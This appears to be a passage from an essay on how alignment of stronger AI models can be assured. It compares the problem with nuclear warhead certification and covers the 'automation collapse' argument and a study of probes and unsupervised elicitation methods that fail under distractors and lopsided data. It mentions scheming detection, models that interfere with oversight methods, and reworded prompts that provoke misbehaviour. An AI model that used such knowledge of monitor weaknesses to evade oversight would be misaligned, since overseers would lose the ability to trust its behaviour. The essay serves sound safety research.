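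A single probability also doesn't show whether failures are independent or shared. In one of the Council's examples, manufacturing varies so much that only 90% of devices work. In another, the devices are practically identical, and engineers are 90% confident that all of them work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first example, but leaves it at 90% in the second. Copies of one AI model resemble the identical devices because they have the same weights, so running more copies offers little protection against a hidden fault in the model.

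The laboratories also have to consider how far a weapon differs from the designs they once tested. Each refurbishment may change little, but the changes add up. The Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to a tested one, and told them to look for ways to measure closeness.

The framework is still in use. JASON (2026), a group of scientists who advise the US government, said that understanding how ageing plutonium affects margins and uncertainties is essential for informing the annual certification. In 2025 President Trump ordered weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether this meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles, as *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses. In September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for the weapons, set off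 an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' tests (NNSA, 2026).

### Where alignment research stands

Alignment research lacks the quick feedback of hurricane forecasting, and it also lacks some of the evidence available for climate models and weapons.

| What people want to know | When they learn the outcome | What they can test first |
|---|---|---|
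| Where a hurricane will go | Within days | The model's forecasts of earlier storms |
| How much the climate will warm | After decades | The past climate and the underlying physics |
| Whether a warhead would work | Perhaps never | Its parts, and simulations of old nuclear tests |
| Whether a stronger AI model is aligned | Perhaps only after it has done harm | Proxies and weaker models |

Weapons laboratories can compare their simulations with records of full nuclear explosions. AI developers have records of how earlier models behaved in use, which are valuable, especially when the next model is similar. But nobody has a record of how a model much more capable than people behaves when it has a real opportunity to do serious harm, and nobody could safely create such a record.

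Alignment researchers therefore study proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, signals inside the model, and its responses to attempts to provoke bad behaviour. An overseer could not easily turn these into a ratio of margin to uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 97% on an honesty test and the developer requires 90%. The margin is 7 points, but no theory or past trial shows that 90% is enough, or how many points of uncertainty to allow in case the test measures caution instead of honesty. Weapons engineers can at least measure some of their thresholds, for example by finding the lowest voltage that sets off a detonator.

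Training a research agent involves a similar gap. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which people want the agent to do, from a training proxy, a related task that people can grade. For example, people might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only how models behave in flawed tests.

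Such training works only if success at the proxy goes with success at the true task, and if both this link and the agent's performance hold up when the agent moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the link between the proxy and the true task than about the move, because nobody can measure that link without a way to grade the true task. The move concerns them less because developers can keep training an agent on the work it does in real use.

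The gap widens further when a method tested on a weaker model is used on a stronger one. The method may stop working, as when a promising method from one of the Anthropic experiments produced no measurable improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Bowkis and colleagues also expect more capable models to have more possible misaligned strategies, so researchers would have more to test for each time. Developers can keep each step small, but small steps add up, as they do when engineers repeatedly refurbish a warhead. A test that was adequate for one agent may be inadequate five agents later, even if nobody could have identified the step at which it stopped being adequate.

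### Does automated safety research still need human arguments?

Developers might hope to avoid much of this difficulty by having AI agents invent the safety methods, while people check only whether the methods work. An argument known as "automation collapse" holds that this leaves people with much the same work of assurance as before:

1. AI agents search for a way to train a safe model, and people accept whatever passes a set of experiments that people designed.
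2. A method can pass these experiments without being safe, especially if the agents searched for methods that pass.
3. So people need an argument that passing the experiments is good evidence of safety, even after such a search.
4. This argument has to deal with the same dangers as an argument for a method that people wrote themselves.
5. So the search and the experiments together amount to a safety method designed by people, and they need the same scrutiny.

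The "collapse" is that a plan to automate safety turns out to be a human-written plan. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agents invented the training methods, but the researchers chose the benchmarks, the hidden tests and the audit. Anyone who used the results to argue that a much stronger model was safe would have to explain why success on those tests should carry over.

The argument still allows automation to be useful, since agents may find good methods far faster than people, and it does not require a new justification for every method. Mathematicians need good reasons to trust Lean's kernel, but they can then use it to check any number of proofs. The argument is a more serious obstacle in alignment because no test of comparable quality exists, and a test that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next.

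If people do find a convincing argument for trusting the experiments, they should ask whether they still need so much automation. For example, they might be able to replace an agent that freely designs its own traps for a model with a simpler attacker that only rewrites conversations until the model misbehaves. The simpler attacker would be easier to analyse because people would have set more of its structure themselves.

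Alternatively, people can check the agents' reasoning as well as their experimental results. This avoids the collapse, but people then have to judge new methods, new kinds of experiment, and arguments that may be hard to follow. They can accept bad work or reject good work. For example, an agent might search through thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a well-behaved model misbehave. That would show a real weakness, but it would be poor evidence that the model has bad aims. To recognize this, a reviewer would need to know how the agent found the request.

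Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using the results to help evaluate the rest. Agents could test ways of using AI to help people judge difficult work, study how models' behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, and develop tools that detect scheming. The agents could keep working while people reviewed their work and stepped in when they found a problem.

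This answers part of the collapse argument. Someone still has to argue that the evidence is good enough, but that is easier if agents have run thousands of experiments on when tests can be trusted. Carlsmith also notes that companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem, because they want to automate much other work that is hard to evaluate. But they may solve it too late for alignment, where mistakes could do more harm and time may be short. The plan also depends on a judgment that experiments cannot fully check. The overseer has to decide whether an aid that helps people judge questions with known answers will also help with questions without them.

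### From easy questions to hard ones

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, from Anthropic and the training programme MATS, tested this kind of step directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (posted February 2026). They examined methods for getting true answers from a language model on questions that people cannot answer themselves.

Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model or method on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what it learns will also work on hard ones. In this study, the researchers used easy questions about which of two numbers is larger to train a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to score whether a statement is true. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known answers. One such method looks for a pattern in the model's activity that gives opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers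 to the same question, since only one can be right.

Both approaches had done well on standard datasets. Canavan and colleagues suspected those datasets were too convenient and built new ones with three difficulties that real tasks may have. They knew the right answers, so they could see when a method failed.

The first difficulty was a feature that stands out more than truth. The methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, and the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked the methods whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements'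 political leaning better than their accuracy.

The next difficulty was a lopsided training set. An overseer who wants to detect malicious computer commands may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any malicious ones. Each method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, scored 0.87 on the larger of two language models but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Training on easy questions about which number is larger thus carried over surprisingly well to computer security in one model and poorly in the other, and an overseer could not have predicted which from the easy questions alone.

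On the mathematics problems, some unsupervised methods did as well or better when every training example was wrong, but much worse when every example was right. The researchers had expected lopsided data to hurt performance in both cases.

The last difficulty was questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions and wanted confident scores for the mathematics and intermediate ones for the opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematics well, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. The shorter account of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, notes that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such a method could be dangerous on a fuzzy question about AI safety, because an overseer might take its confidence to mean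 that the question had a clear answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining easy-to-hard training with unsupervised methods. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably.

The study used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and had them answer without writing out any reasoning, so newer models may do better. It tested only some methods, and it mixed school mathematics with political opinions, which nobody would normally do. It also left out models that deliberately interfere with the method. The results therefore give stronger evidence that success on convenient data can mislead than they do that easy-to-hard generalisation cannot work.

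As Parker's view suggests, an overseer can make the test resemble the intended use in the ways most likely to matter. If the real data will contain few malicious examples, or a popular opinion that may be wrong, the test data should too. But the overseer can do this only for difficulties that somebody has thought of. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody would have the right answers to check the method against, so it could be failing from the start without anyone knowing until the damage was done.
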